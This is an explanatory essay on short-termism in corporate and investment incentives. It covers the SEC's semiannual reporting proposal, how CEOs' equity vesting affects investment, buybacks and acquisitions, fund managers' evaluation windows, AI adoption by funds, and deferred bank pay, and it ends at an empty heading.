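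In a 2019 survey by the Nasdaq exchange, 75% of 183 listed companies thought that they or their investors would benefit from half-yearly reports. But *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll* (Cohn, 2026) reported that most investors surveyed wanted to keep quarterly reporting. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and two bodies for financial advisers warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients.

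The public response was unusually large. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page, reports more than 200,000 comments and cites an Ohio State University tracker in which 99% of them were opposed. The SEC's chairman replied that the letters reflected a misunderstanding of the proposal. The 99% is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of investors' opinion, because people who respond to a campaign are not a cross-section of investors.

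The stronger objections concern effects on others, which a company has no reason to consider when it chooses how often to report. One company's results help investors value its competitors and help those competitors decide what to build. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that giving companies a choice could make the market less standardised, and the SEC accepts that comparisons would become harder. Some accounting researchers still support the choice, arguing that companies differ too much for one frequency to suit them all.

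The Committee argues that short-term pressure comes from share prices, analysts and managers' careers, which a new form would not change. It also points to listed companies' heavy spending on AI. But its letter overstates Stein's work by saying he demonstrated that short-termism does not arise from how often companies disclose information. Stein did not study disclosure frequency, and Gigler and colleagues wrote their paper partly to fill that gap.

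The comment period closed on 6 July 2026, and the SEC still listed the rule as proposed at the end of that month. On 24 November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still discussed it as a proposal. In that article, four professors argued that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates the harms.

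### Fewer reports, same incentives

Dropping the 10-Q would not necessarily end the quarterly earnings target. Companies usually announce their earnings in a press release, often before they file the formal report, and no SEC rule requires that release. In 2024 larger companies issued one with 92% of their quarterly and annual filings, and smaller companies with 56%. Research cited by the SEC found that share prices respond to the press release but barely react when the formal report repeats the news. A company that kept the release and dropped the 10-Q would have less paperwork, but its finance chief would still face analysts' forecasts every three months. Many lenders would also keep asking for quarterly accounts.

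A company could give up the press release too, but investors might suspect that it had something to hide. When companies on the Tel Aviv exchange switched to half-yearly reports, their share prices fell. Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016) modelled a similar problem, as Kraft and colleagues explain. Managers might do better if they could all promise to disclose less and invest for the long run, but the promise is not credible, because each manager will want to publish good figures when she has them. Investors then take silence as bad news, so managers all end up disclosing more and investing less.

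Some companies have stopped reporting quarterly anyway. Unilever, the consumer goods company, did so in 2009, and Paul Polman, its chief executive at the time, later said that it no longer debated whether to delay a product launch for the sake of the quarter. Polman had reason to speak well of his own decision, but the example suggests that a large company can change what its investors expect if its leaders are willing to accept some suspicion.

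Few British companies stopped reporting quarterly when they were allowed to, so an optional rule would probably do little about short-termism, even if it saved accounting fees. A compulsory change might do more, since no company would look evasive for obeying it, and the old American evidence gives some reason to expect higher investment. But every investor would then get information less often, including those in companies where quarterly reports do no harm.

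Either change would make near-term signals less frequent without lengthening anyone's incentive horizon. An executive who plans to sell her shares in March will care about the March price whether the last report covered three months or six.

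## Chief executives in the quarters when their shares vest

Outsiders rarely know when a chief executive plans to sell her shares, but they can often work out when she will first be allowed to. Companies pay chief executives partly in shares and in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. An executive cannot sell the shares or use the options until they vest. Some grants vest all at once and others in yearly instalments. If she receives 40,000 shares in March 2023 and they vest in four equal instalments, 10,000 vest each March from 2024 to 2027. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) cites research finding that most grants take three to five years to vest in full. The finance professor Zacharias Sautner wrote on the blog of the Frankfurt School, a German business school, that vesting periods are usually the only explicit barrier to executives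 cashing out early.

Vesting tends to lead to selling because a chief executive's wealth and career both depend on one company, and selling some shares spreads the risk. She may already own vested shares, but boards often require her to keep shares worth some multiple of her salary, and typically only vested ones count. She may also want to keep enough to protect her voting power or to look confident in the company. Once newly vested shares take her above the level she must or wants to keep, she can sell the surplus. Vesting also usually brings a tax bill, and she may sell some of the new shares to pay it.

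The timing of pay therefore matters separately from its size. Suppose two chief executives each hold $10 million of shares, but one will sell $4 million this quarter and the other will sell nothing for five years. If both push the share price up by 5% for a few months, the first gains $200,000 and the second gains nothing. In Stein's model they would put different weights on today's price, but a researcher looking only at total holdings would treat them as identical. This may be why earlier studies of total holdings disagreed about whether owning shares tempts executives to manipulate their accounts.

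### Dates fixed years earlier

Comparing chief executives who sell shares with those who don't could be misleading. A chief executive who privately expects a bad year may sell her shares and cut investment for that reason, without either decision causing the other. Another may sell at short notice because she needs cash, so she would have had no reason to change the company's plans beforehand.

Edmans and colleagues measured how much equity was due to vest in each quarter. That amount depends mainly on grants made several years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect the company's current investment opportunities. The chief executive also knows the amount in advance and has time to act on it.

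The study's worked example is James McCann, chief executive of the American florist 1-800-Flowers. In June 2008 McCann had 20,000 unvested options to buy shares at $8.45, and a year later he had 10,000, so 10,000 had vested in between. Another 10,000, at $6.52, vested over the same period. The expiry dates indicate that both lots vested in the last three months of 2008. An option's value moves less than one for one with the share price, so the study counted the 20,000 vested options as about 16,300 shares, worth $98,400 at the market price of $6.02.

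At that price McCann would have lost money by exercising either lot of options, since both set a purchase price above the market price. Edmans and colleagues repeated their analysis counting such options as worth nothing, and their results did not change.

The study covered 26,724 quarters of data from American listed companies between 2006 and 2010, and compared each company with itself in other quarters. When the chief executive's vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, growth in investment (research plus net capital spending) was lower by an annualised 0.2% of total assets. That is 11% of the average company's ratio of investment to assets, or about $1.8 million a year for the median company, which had assets of $856 million.

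The effect is clearer in the growth of investment than in its level. When Edmans and colleagues used the level, only one of their five measures showed a fall significant at the usual 5% threshold. They suggest that a company can slow its hiring of researchers more easily than lay them off. Investment growth also partly recovered over the next three quarters, so some chief executives probably postponed projects instead of cancelling them.

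### Did boards choose the dates?

Investment still fell in vesting quarters when Edmans and colleagues dropped all grants less than two years old, which are the ones a board could most plausibly have timed to vest when it already expected investment to dip. With older grants, a board would have to forecast a dip in a particular quarter years ahead. Investment also fell when they dropped grants that vest only if the company meets a performance target, where a cut in spending might itself trigger the vesting.

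*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2020) offers a better answer because it studies companies that changed vesting dates for a reason unrelated to their investment plans. In the mid-2000s a new American accounting rule, FAS 123-R, required companies to deduct the cost of employees' options from profit. Options that had already vested were exempt, so hundreds of companies (more than 700, according to an early draft, Ladika and Sautner, 2014) removed the waiting periods before the rule applied to them. Their executives could suddenly cash in options they had expected to wait years for.

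A company had to comply from the start of a financial year, so the timing depended on when its financial year ended. Few companies would have chosen their year-end with their mid-2000s investment plans in mind. Ladika and Sautner therefore treat the timing as almost random, and find that chief executives cut investment and reported higher short-term earnings after vesting sped up.

Companies still chose whether to speed up vesting, and those that did so to protect reported profit may already have been unusually short-termist. Comparing companies that the rule reached early with those it reached later helps address this problem. But the rule might also have affected spending directly, by lowering the profits that companies expected to report. The study is most persuasive alongside the work on ordinary vesting, which has different weaknesses but found the same result.

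### Was the lost investment worth having?

If chief executives tend to spend too much, caring more about the share price in a vesting quarter could make them cut wasteful spending. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of efficiency and found none. When more equity vested, running costs did not fall relative to sales, and sales did not grow faster. This is weak evidence against the efficiency explanation, since a chief executive might cancel a pet project without also bargaining harder over raw materials.

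The recovery in later quarters doesn't settle the question either. Edmans and colleagues argue that a company would be unlikely to restart a wasteful project. But a chief executive who enjoys wasteful projects might well return to them after selling her shares.

The cuts were concentrated in companies where institutions and other large shareholders owned less of the stock. Such shareholders have more reason to study a company's long-run value, so a boost to one quarter's earnings is less likely to impress them. This pattern is some evidence that the cuts did not mainly remove waste, although large shareholders may have already stopped the waste in the companies they watched. The cuts were also clearer in large and old companies. Stein's model would predict this, because current earnings are a better guide to the future in those companies.

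Even if the cuts were harmful, the pay contract might still be the best one available. A chief executive who has to wait ten years for her shares bears a lot of risk she cannot control, and she will want more pay in return. A board could reasonably accept some lost investment to avoid paying her more.

### Good news before the sale

Cutting research spending raises this quarter's earnings, but the company announces them only after the quarter ends, when the chief executive may already have sold her shares. She gains more if investors hear the good news sooner. Edmans and colleagues found that in quarters when more equity vested, analysts raised their earnings forecasts more, and companies issued positive guidance more often but negative guidance no more often. Share prices rose by an average of 2.5%, relative to the market, in the three days around an announcement of positive guidance.

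Companies were also more likely to beat the forecast by up to one cent a share when more equity vested. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity raised the chance by 4 percentage points, from an average of 11.1%, but did not raise the chance of beating the forecast by more than a cent. This is consistent with chief executives sharing as much good news as they can before selling, while leaving just enough room to avoid missing the forecast.

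Edmans and co-authors also found in 2018 that chief executives shift news releases into the months when their equity vests and out of the months on either side. Edmans, Fang and Huang note in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (2022) that even a little vesting equity seems to be enough, probably because changing the timing of news does the company little lasting harm. For example, announcing a new product three weeks early does much less harm than not developing one.

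The sums involved seem small for a chief executive to cut investment over. Edmans and colleagues calculate that chief executives sold an average of $958,000 of shares in the 20 trading days after positive guidance, so a 2.5% price rise was worth about $24,000. They argue that such sums can still influence behaviour, because executives made similar amounts from illegally backdating their options, and fees averaging $1,000 get more directors to attend board meetings.

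But the $24,000 is the gain on everything they sold, including shares that had vested long before. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with only $140,000 more in sales that quarter, and 2.5% of that is $3,500. Vesting and selling are less closely linked than the theory might suggest. Vesting equity averaged $785,000 a quarter and was zero in 62% of quarters, which implies a standard deviation of at least $1 million. So chief executives sold at most about 14 cents more in the same quarter for each extra dollar that vested.

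An average like this can hide a minority who sell a great deal and who may account for most of the effect. The typical chief executive also has a reason to limit any cuts to investment, since she holds an average of $5.7 million in unvested equity that would lose value if the company suffered later. (Long vesting can instead encourage short-termism when a chief executive might be replaced before her options vest, according to a model in Laux's 2011 paper *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*.) A small fall in investment is therefore more plausible than a large one would be.

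### Buybacks, acquisitions and what followed

Nobody can observe what a cancelled project would have earned, so the investment studies cannot show whether shareholders were worse off. Edmans and colleagues then studied buybacks and acquisitions, two decisions whose results researchers can follow for years. They collected data on monthly buybacks by hand from company filings and matched it with vesting equity between 2006 and 2015.

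| | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance in any month | 24.5% | 5.7% |
| Added by one standard deviation more vesting equity | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Difference in return in the first year after, relative to the market | −0.44% | −0.25% |
| Difference in the second year | −0.44% | −0.24% |
| Second-year return for the fifth with most vesting equity, relative to similar companies | −1.0% to −1.6% | −1.0% to −1.5% |

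Returns after buybacks were another 0.19% lower in the third year. After acquisitions, returns stayed weak for up to four years against some benchmarks. Companies paid for the extra acquisitions entirely in cash, which investors tend to welcome more than payment in new shares.

Bazaarvoice illustrates how this could happen. It bought a competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued on competition grounds. Bazaarvoice eventually had to give up PowerReviews, and its shares fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the deal would leave them with "literally, no other competitors", so they had some reason to expect trouble.

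Company accounts provide more systematic evidence. A company that pays more for a business than its identifiable assets are worth records the difference as goodwill, and must write it down if the business later proves less valuable. When chief executives had one standard deviation more equity vesting, write-downs over three years were higher by 0.35% of the deal's price. The average write-down was 9.94%. This suggests that chief executives with more vesting equity overpay slightly more, at their shareholders' expense.

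The loss from buybacks is less certain. If a company pays $100 for a share worth $99, the shareholders who stay lose a dollar and the one who sold gains it. Edmans and colleagues count this as a loss to existing shareholders whether or not the buyback caused the later fall in price, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the cause. In months when companies bought back shares, they bought about 0.41% of their market value on average. For a company worth $5.5 billion, the sample average, that is about $23 million. If the shares were merely overpriced, returns that are 1.1% lower over three years would cost the remaining shareholders about $240,000. If the buyback itself damaged the business, for example by using up money that could have funded good projects, they would lose 1.1% of the whole company, or about $59 million.

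The lower figure seems closer to the truth, since buybacks rose by only about $0.5 million a month, which could hardly cause $59 million of damage. Almeida and colleagues also found no loss of shareholder value after buybacks aimed at earnings targets, even though investment fell.

Chief executives sold more than twice as much of their own stock in the two days after announcing a buyback as in the two days before, even though companies often justify buybacks by saying that their shares are cheap. Company rules often let executives trade only at certain times, which may explain some of the timing, but not why someone who thinks the shares are cheap would sell them.

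### Should investors have seen it coming?

If vesting dates are predictable, investors should expect flattering news around them and discount it. In Stein's model, managers still raise current earnings at the expense of later ones, but the share price stays accurate because investors allow for this, so later returns should not be unusually low. Edmans and colleagues found poor returns afterwards, which suggests that investors did not fully allow for vesting. They may find vesting schedules too hard to piece together, or pay attention only to how much chief executives earn.

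This conclusion depends on measuring returns accurately over several years, which is difficult because small errors in the benchmark add up. A gap of 0.44% a year is less than 0.04% a month. Edmans and colleagues therefore compared returns with those of the whole market, the company's industry, and companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance. The results for buybacks were similar with all three benchmarks. The results for acquisitions were weaker. All 12 estimates were negative, but only five were statistically significant.

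Another problem is that the measure of vesting equity counts shares at their market value, so it rises with the share price. A company's returns after its price has peaked will look poor beside its returns in other years, so comparing a company with itself could produce part of the pattern. Ranking companies against one another by vesting equity within the same month avoids this. The top fifth still did worse than similar companies in the second year after a buyback, so the measurement problem is unlikely to explain the whole result.

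Moore (2020) confirmed the link between vesting and buybacks in a smaller sample of large companies, but did not examine long-run returns. The evidence that vesting changes what chief executives do is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much shareholders lose, which comes mainly from one study.

### The SEC's plan for pay disclosure

All the work by Edmans and colleagues depends on rules that the SEC introduced in 2006, which made companies report each executive's awards grant by grant. On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed replacing the tables that contain this information. The proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), is meant to reduce the burden on companies, but it would keep the data these studies use on chief executives and might improve them.

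Under the SEC's proposal, a new table would track each award from the year the company grants it until it vests or the executive exercises or loses it. The law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains that the table would give the amount vested each year, so researchers would no longer need to infer it by subtraction, as they did for McCann's options. They would still have to work out the quarter in which it vested.

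The main loss would be data on other executives. Most companies would report on only their chief executive and chief financial officer, instead of five or more people, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). That would make it harder to study, for example, a head of research whose shares are about to vest. The current rules remain in force, and even if the SEC adopted the proposed ones in 2027, companies with calendar financial years would not have to use them until 2029.

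A separate SEC proposal from May 2026 is a bigger threat to this research. It would extend lighter pay disclosure to about 81% of public companies, according to Debevoise's *Executive Compensation Impacts of the SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework* (2026). Those companies could drop the table that reports options exercised and shares vested. They would still have to list the awards outstanding at the end of each year, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*. Researchers could use those lists to estimate how many options had vested, but they would lose the direct count of vested shares. What these companies would have to disclose depends on how the SEC combines its two proposals.

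The November table could also help investors, many of whom told the SEC that they struggle to follow an award from grant to payout. If they could easily see that a chief executive had $3 million of shares vesting in March, they might be more sceptical of a buyback announced in February. The share price would then be more accurate, and people who bought then would be less likely to overpay. But if Stein is right, the chief executive would still have a reason to inflate the March price.

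## Fund managers and the three-year evaluation window

Many of the investors whom chief executives try to impress are agents too. A 30-year-old nurse who pays into a pension won't need the money for decades. Until then, her pension fund's investment committee decides how much to put into, say, American shares, and hires an outside investment firm to choose them. A portfolio manager at that firm does the buying and selling. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) puts the assets of pension funds, endowments, foundations and sovereign wealth funds at about $37 trillion in 2018, most of it invested by outside firms.

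A nurse with a pension cares what it will be worth when she retires. The committee overseeing her pension fund closely watches the investment firm's returns over the past few years, and the firm judges its portfolio manager over a similar period. Households that buy a mutual fund directly have fewer intermediaries, but they can withdraw their money at any time, so the manager may lose clients after one bad quarter.

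Since 2005 the SEC has required American mutual funds to disclose how they pay their portfolio managers. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2019), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, collected these disclosures for more than 4,500 funds from 2006 to 2011. Almost all the funds paid bonuses, and 79% tied the bonus explicitly to the fund's investment performance. The evaluation window ranged from one quarter to ten years and averaged three years. Among funds that gave figures, about 70% allowed a bonus at least as large as the manager's salary, and about 35% allowed a bonus more than twice the salary.

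A manager can usually earn this bonus in a year when her clients lose money, as long as she beats a benchmark. The benchmark may be a share index or the average of similar funds. Evans, Gómez and colleagues found that 71% of managers had to beat similar funds. The investment firm's interest is different, because it typically earns a percentage of the assets it manages and so profits from attracting and keeping money. About half the funds that Ma and colleagues studied also linked the manager's bonus to the firm's profits.

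### How long skill takes to show

Three years is too short to tell a good fund manager from a lucky one, even though it is 12 times as long as the quarter that worries a finance chief. Suppose a manager beats her benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and luck makes the yearly figure vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Her information ratio, which is the first number divided by the second, is 0.5.

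Over *T* years her expected lead grows in proportion to *T*. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of her total lead grows only with the square root of *T*. Her t-statistic, which compares her average lead with the uncertainty about it, therefore has an expected value of

*t = 0.5·√T*

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they rule out luck. A manager with a true annual information ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 2 after (2/0.5)² = 16 years. She has only a 50% chance of reaching 2 by then, because her luck is as likely to be bad as good. For an 80% chance she would need about 32 years, which is most of a career.

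| Years of results | Expected t-statistic | Chance that she trails the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 19% |
| 5 | 1.12 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.58 | 6% |
| 16 | 2.00 | 2% |

These figures assume that the manager's skill never changes and that her luck in one year doesn't affect her luck in the next. They also assume that she is very good. Genuineimpact's *The Limits of Performance Persistence* reports that 79% of actively managed funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025. A manager with an information ratio of 0.25 would need 64 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

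Suppose a pension committee hires 100 managers, of whom 20 are as good as this one and 80 have no skill. After three years it fires everyone who trails the benchmark. It loses about 4 of the skilled managers and 40 of the others, so 29% of those who remain are skilled, up from 20%. Waiting ten years would have raised the share to only 32%, because half the unskilled managers beat the benchmark over any period. Waiting helps more if the committee also uses a stricter test. If it keeps only managers whose t-statistic is above 1, it loses 11 of its 20 skilled managers after three years but only 6 after ten.

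### Hiring after good years

Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, studied how 3,400 plan sponsors (the organisations behind pension plans and similar pools of money) hired and fired investment firms between 1994 and 2003. The sponsors hired firms that had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, but those firms did not go on beating it. LeCompte, who summarised an earlier draft for the research site CXO Advisory, reports that managers of American shares were 12.0% ahead over the three years before the sponsor hired them and 0.7% ahead over the three years after. We would expect a drop like this from the arithmetic above, since most managers who are 12% ahead after three years have had a lot of luck.

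Sponsors fired firms for various reasons, including poor returns. A sponsor that replaced one firm with another would have done just as well by keeping the old one, so any money it spent on the change was wasted.

Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz later compared the firms that sponsors chose with those they could have hired instead. A 2020 working paper covered $1.6 trillion of mandates, and the published version kept only the American sponsors, who made 5,245 decisions about $1.1 trillion between 2002 and 2017. In the three years after hiring, the chosen firms did 0.93% worse than others offering the same kind of investment, a shortfall of $930,000 on a $100 million mandate. Public pension systems accounted for the whole shortfall. Other sponsors' choices did about as well as the alternatives.

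Sponsors also did not choose firms on past performance alone. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past returns raised a firm's chance of selection by about 29%. A personal connection with the sponsor's staff raised it by 18%, as did a connection with the sponsor's consultant. Goyal and colleagues found no sign that connected firms earned higher returns or charged lower fees.

A committee may keep choosing firms with three good years behind them because its members also answer to someone. They would find it easier to defend hiring a firm that did well for three years and then failed than one that was already behind when they hired it. Using consultants also gives a committee some protection from bad headlines.

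### How the window changes what managers buy

Clients' mistakes are costly mainly because they change how managers invest. A manager who expects clients to leave after a period of poor returns has reason to avoid investments that might cause one, even if they are likely to pay off later.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applies this to arbitrage, which here means buying something underpriced and waiting for its price to recover. A small number of specialists do most arbitrage, and they use other people's money, so it may not correct mistaken prices as economists had often assumed.

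Suppose a share is worth $100 and sells for $80. A manager buys it, and the price falls to $60. If she was right about its value, the share is now a better buy, because the gain from waiting has risen from 25% to 67%. But her clients see a 25% loss and cannot tell whether she was early or wrong. If they take their money out, she has to sell at $60. If she foresees this, she will buy less at the start, and the share will stay underpriced for longer. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that arbitrage can fail in extreme circumstances, when prices are furthest from true values and correcting them would do the most good.

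Clients have good reason to withdraw after a large loss, because it is some evidence of a bad manager. A fund can partly protect itself with a lockup, a term that stops clients from withdrawing for a set period, but clients then risk being stuck with an unskilled manager and want compensation for that risk. *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* models this bargain, with numbers chosen to match data on hedge funds. In the model, the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation. Among funds that survive the first year, the sacrifice falls to 0.80 points.

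A bonus can also tempt a manager to gamble. Suppose she earns $10,000 for every percentage point by which she beats her benchmark this year, and pays no penalty if she trails it. At the end of June she is level with it. If luck in the second half has a standard deviation of 3 points, she can expect a bonus of about $12,000. If she doubles that to 6 points by taking bigger bets, she can expect $24,000, although her clients get more risk and no more return. If she were 10 points ahead or 10 points behind, doubling the risk would add only about $1,200 to her expected bonus.

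Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan (2019), in *Do Portfolio Manager Contracts Contract Portfolio Management?*, studied 3,265 American share funds and found that managers close to their benchmark at mid-year increased risk the most in the second half. This pattern was strongest in funds that named a clear benchmark for the manager's bonus, and absent in funds without performance pay. Managers with more of their own money in the fund shifted risk less.

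An early draft, *Portfolio manager compensation and mutual fund performance* (Ma, Tang and Gómez, 2016), reported that managers with performance pay shifted risk less than others, and less still if their evaluation windows were longer. This finding and that of Lee and colleagues could both be right if performance pay discourages most managers from shifting risk but tempts those near their benchmark to take more. A longer window would mean fewer deadlines but would not remove the temptation, since Lee and colleagues found the same behaviour in the last six months of an assumed two-year window.

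Managers may also choose investments that reveal their skill sooner. After three years, a manager has 12 results to show if each of her ideas takes three months to pay off, but only one if each takes three years. *An Equilibrium Model of Career Concerns, Investment Horizons, and Mutual Fund Value Added* (van Binsbergen, Han and colleagues, 2021) models this choice. In the model, career concerns, which made Holmstrom's managers work harder, lead managers to trade faster. A new manager gains a great deal if quick trades show that she is good, because investors then put large sums into her fund for the rest of her career. If the trades show that she is bad, she can limit her loss by leaving the industry.

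In the model, so many new managers crowd into quick trades that the profits from them shrink. Established managers with good reputations have less to prove and move into slower investments, which face less competition. Data on American mutual funds over 59 years fit this account. New and small funds traded more, while old and large ones traded less and produced most of the industry's value. High-turnover funds, which replaced their holdings quickly, added almost no value.

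Van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest that small, fast-trading funds are useful because they reveal which managers deserve more money, even though their trading looks short-termist. If this is right, some low-value trading is needed to identify good managers, and savers would take longer to find them if a rule made new managers invest slowly.

### Would longer windows help?

An investment firm can choose whether to penalize its manager when clients leave. *Contract Evaluation Horizon and Fund Performance* (2025) compares managers whose pay depends on long-term performance with managers on shorter contracts. Those on longer contracts were more likely to make long-term investments, and they earned better returns.

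Someone still has to bear the cost of withdrawals. The same study found that long contracts were more common in firms with patient clients and enough resources to cope with a temporary loss of cash. Such firms might get better results under any contract, because they can wait for an investment to recover and good managers may prefer to work where they can do so.

Evidence on how long funds hold their shares raises the same difficulty. In *Holding Horizon*, Lan, Moneta and Wermers (2024) ranked American share funds by how long they had owned their stocks, relative to funds with a similar style. The fifth of funds with the shortest holding periods had owned their stocks for 1.1 years on average, and the fifth with the longest for 4.8 years.

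Lan and colleagues found that the tenth of funds with the longest holding periods earned 7% to 9% more over the next five years than their risk would explain. They beat the tenth with the shortest periods by 5% to 12%, depending on the method of risk adjustment. The stocks that long-holding funds favoured also beat those that short-holding funds favoured by more than 3% a year. The companies that long-holding funds favoured later reported better earnings news, so the managers seem to have understood the businesses well. Their portfolios differed from their benchmarks about as much as those of other active funds, so they were not simply copying an index.

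This is good evidence that patient investing can raise returns, but not that it would do so for everyone. Lan and colleagues argue that only managers skilled at long-range forecasting will risk holding a stock through several bad quarters. If so, an ordinary manager who had to keep her stocks for five years would own ordinary stocks for longer. The long-holding funds also attracted more patient clients, partly by charging fees that discourage people from buying and selling fund shares quickly.

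The apparent benefit of a longer evaluation window can depend heavily on differences between firms, as Ma and colleagues' work on pay shows. In their 2016 draft, a window 1.2 years longer went with a risk-adjusted return 0.27 to 0.36 percentage points higher each year, a large gain for a change in a bonus formula. But in the published paper, they controlled for a comprehensive list of differences between firms, funds and managers, and found little evidence that any pay arrangement went with better performance.

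Ma and colleagues think the published result fits a world in which each firm already uses the contract that suits it. Pay could still matter, just as glasses can help the people who wear them even if those people see about as well as people who don't. If firms have mostly chosen well, making all of them adopt longer windows would help less than the 2016 figures implied, and might hurt some.

A rule requiring firms to lengthen their evaluation windows would help to settle the matter, and China has introduced something close to one. Caixin's *China Ties Fund Pay to Long-Term Returns in Industry Overhaul* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Asset Management Association of China finalised guidelines that tie managers' pay to long-term returns instead of fund size. The final version largely follows the draft described in Cao's *China's Securities Regulator Moves to Link Public Fund Manager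 Pay With Results* (2025). If the manager of a share fund trails the benchmark by more than 10 percentage points over three years and the fund loses money, her firm must cut her performance pay by at least 30%. She must also invest at least 40% of that pay in her own funds.

The Chinese rules treat three years as long-term, although that is only the average American window. Luck will still decide many cases. When the draft rules came out, 37% of 3,757 Chinese share funds were more than 10 points behind their benchmarks over three years, and 26% were more than 10 points ahead. That spread very roughly suggests that a fund's return strays from its benchmark by about 12 points a year. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 would then fall more than 10 points behind in about 9% of three-year periods, and one with no skill in about 32%. The rule would catch far more bad managers than good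 ones, but a manager who is 11 points behind with a few months left would have a strong incentive to gamble.

China is also trying to make clients more patient. From May 2026, funds there must disclose long-term returns in their periodic reports instead of short-term ones, according to *China strengthens long-term performance disclosure for mutual funds* (Zhou, 2026). With so many changes at once, researchers will struggle to isolate the effect of the three-year window. They could start by comparing firms that already used three-year windows with firms that had to adopt them.

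### AI and quick information

New technology can make managers focus more on the short term even if their contracts stay the same. In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You (2026) studied 3,642 US equity funds between 2010 and 2023. They used managers' published biographies to identify those with AI expertise, and counted a fund as an AI adopter from the quarter it first hired such a manager. By 2023, 172 funds had adopted AI, about 8% of the total.

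Before adopting AI, these funds had an average turnover of 0.598, almost the same as the 0.600 for similar funds that never adopted it. Afterwards, their turnover rose to 0.811, while turnover at the other funds barely changed. The extra increase of 0.206 shrank to 0.049 once Huang and You controlled for other fund characteristics, so AI may explain only a small part of it.

The change in what fund managers seemed to know is more informative. After they adopted AI, their trades predicted companies' earnings over the next four quarters more accurately, but earnings nine to twelve quarters ahead less accurately. This was also true of stocks that a fund owned both before and after adoption, so the managers had not simply moved into companies whose near-term earnings were easier to predict.

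Huang and You give two reasons. First, someone who correctly forecasts next quarter's earnings can take her profit within months, whereas unrelated shocks have time to spoil the profit from a two-year forecast. Second, machine-learning systems need many examples, and a decade of quarterly accounts yields fewer than 30 usable observations of earnings three years ahead. Pension committees face a similar shortage of data when they judge a manager from her record.

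Huang and You describe this as a rational shift of attention, which need not be short-termism in the strict sense. If near-term information is more profitable, a fund's clients may be better off, and any harm is more likely to reach other people through share prices. When AI-adopting funds owned more of a company, its share price reflected near-term earnings better and long-term earnings worse. The company's investment also followed its share price less closely, perhaps because the price had become a poorer guide to which projects were worth starting. This does not show that the company's managers invested badly, since they may have compensated by relying more on their own knowledge.

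Most of the data predate generative AI, and the funds mainly used older kinds of machine learning. Newer systems can analyze text about a company's management and competitors as well as its figures, so they may be more useful for long-range forecasts. But a manager evaluated over three years would still have reason to prefer information that is profitable within that period.

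## Deferred and recoverable pay

A company that pays a manager this year for this year's results gives her little reason to care what happens afterwards. It can lengthen her incentive horizon by making her wait for part of the money, or by taking the money back if the results don't last.

Under deferral, a bank might award a bonus in March 2027 and pay it over the next four years. Long vesting periods delay shares in the same way, and what the manager receives also depends on the share price. In 2017 the UK government proposed lengthening the minimum vesting period for executives from three years to five, as VoxEU reported. A holding requirement stops the manager from selling shares even after they vest, and can still apply after she leaves the job. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, argued in the Financial Times in 2009 that senior executives should keep most of their shares at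 least until they retire. He also wanted share awards to keep to their original schedule after an executive left, which would remove the temptation to resign while the share price is high.

If the work turns out badly, an employer can cancel pay it has not yet handed over. This is forfeiture, which British regulators call malus. Clawback, which takes back pay the employee already has, is harder to enforce because she may have spent the money or go to court to keep it.

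### How long to wait

In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) analyse how long a principal should wait before paying an agent. Waiting gives the principal more information about the work, but agents are usually less patient than principals and want more money if it comes later.

Suppose a banker can screen a loan carefully, which takes time and effort she values at 10. The loan then has a 10% chance of defaulting, compared with 30% if she is careless. Defaults are equally likely at any time over three years. The bank cannot see how careful she was, so it pays her a bonus only if the loan has not defaulted by the payment date. She discounts the future at 10% a year, and the bank does not discount it.

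After one year, care has raised her chance of getting the bonus by only 6.67 percentage points, from 90% to 96.67%. The bonus must therefore be about 165 (10 × 1.1 ÷ 0.0667) to make care worth her while.

| Wait | Chance of no default yet, if careful | If careless | Bonus needed | Expected cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.7% | 90% | 165 | 160 |
| 2 years | 93.3% | 80% | 91 | 85 |
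| 3 years | 90% | 70% | 67 | 60 |
| 5 years | 90% | 70% | 81 | 72 |

Waiting three years instead of one saves the bank about 100. Most of the one-year bonus would have rewarded luck, because even a careless banker would usually have collected it. If the bank waits longer than three years, it has to pay more without learning anything, since no more information arrives after the third year.

A bank that bears its own losses would defer pay for three years without being told to. The case for outside pressure is that boards may set pay badly or shareholders may want risks that harm other people.

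### Shareholders vote for longer-term pay

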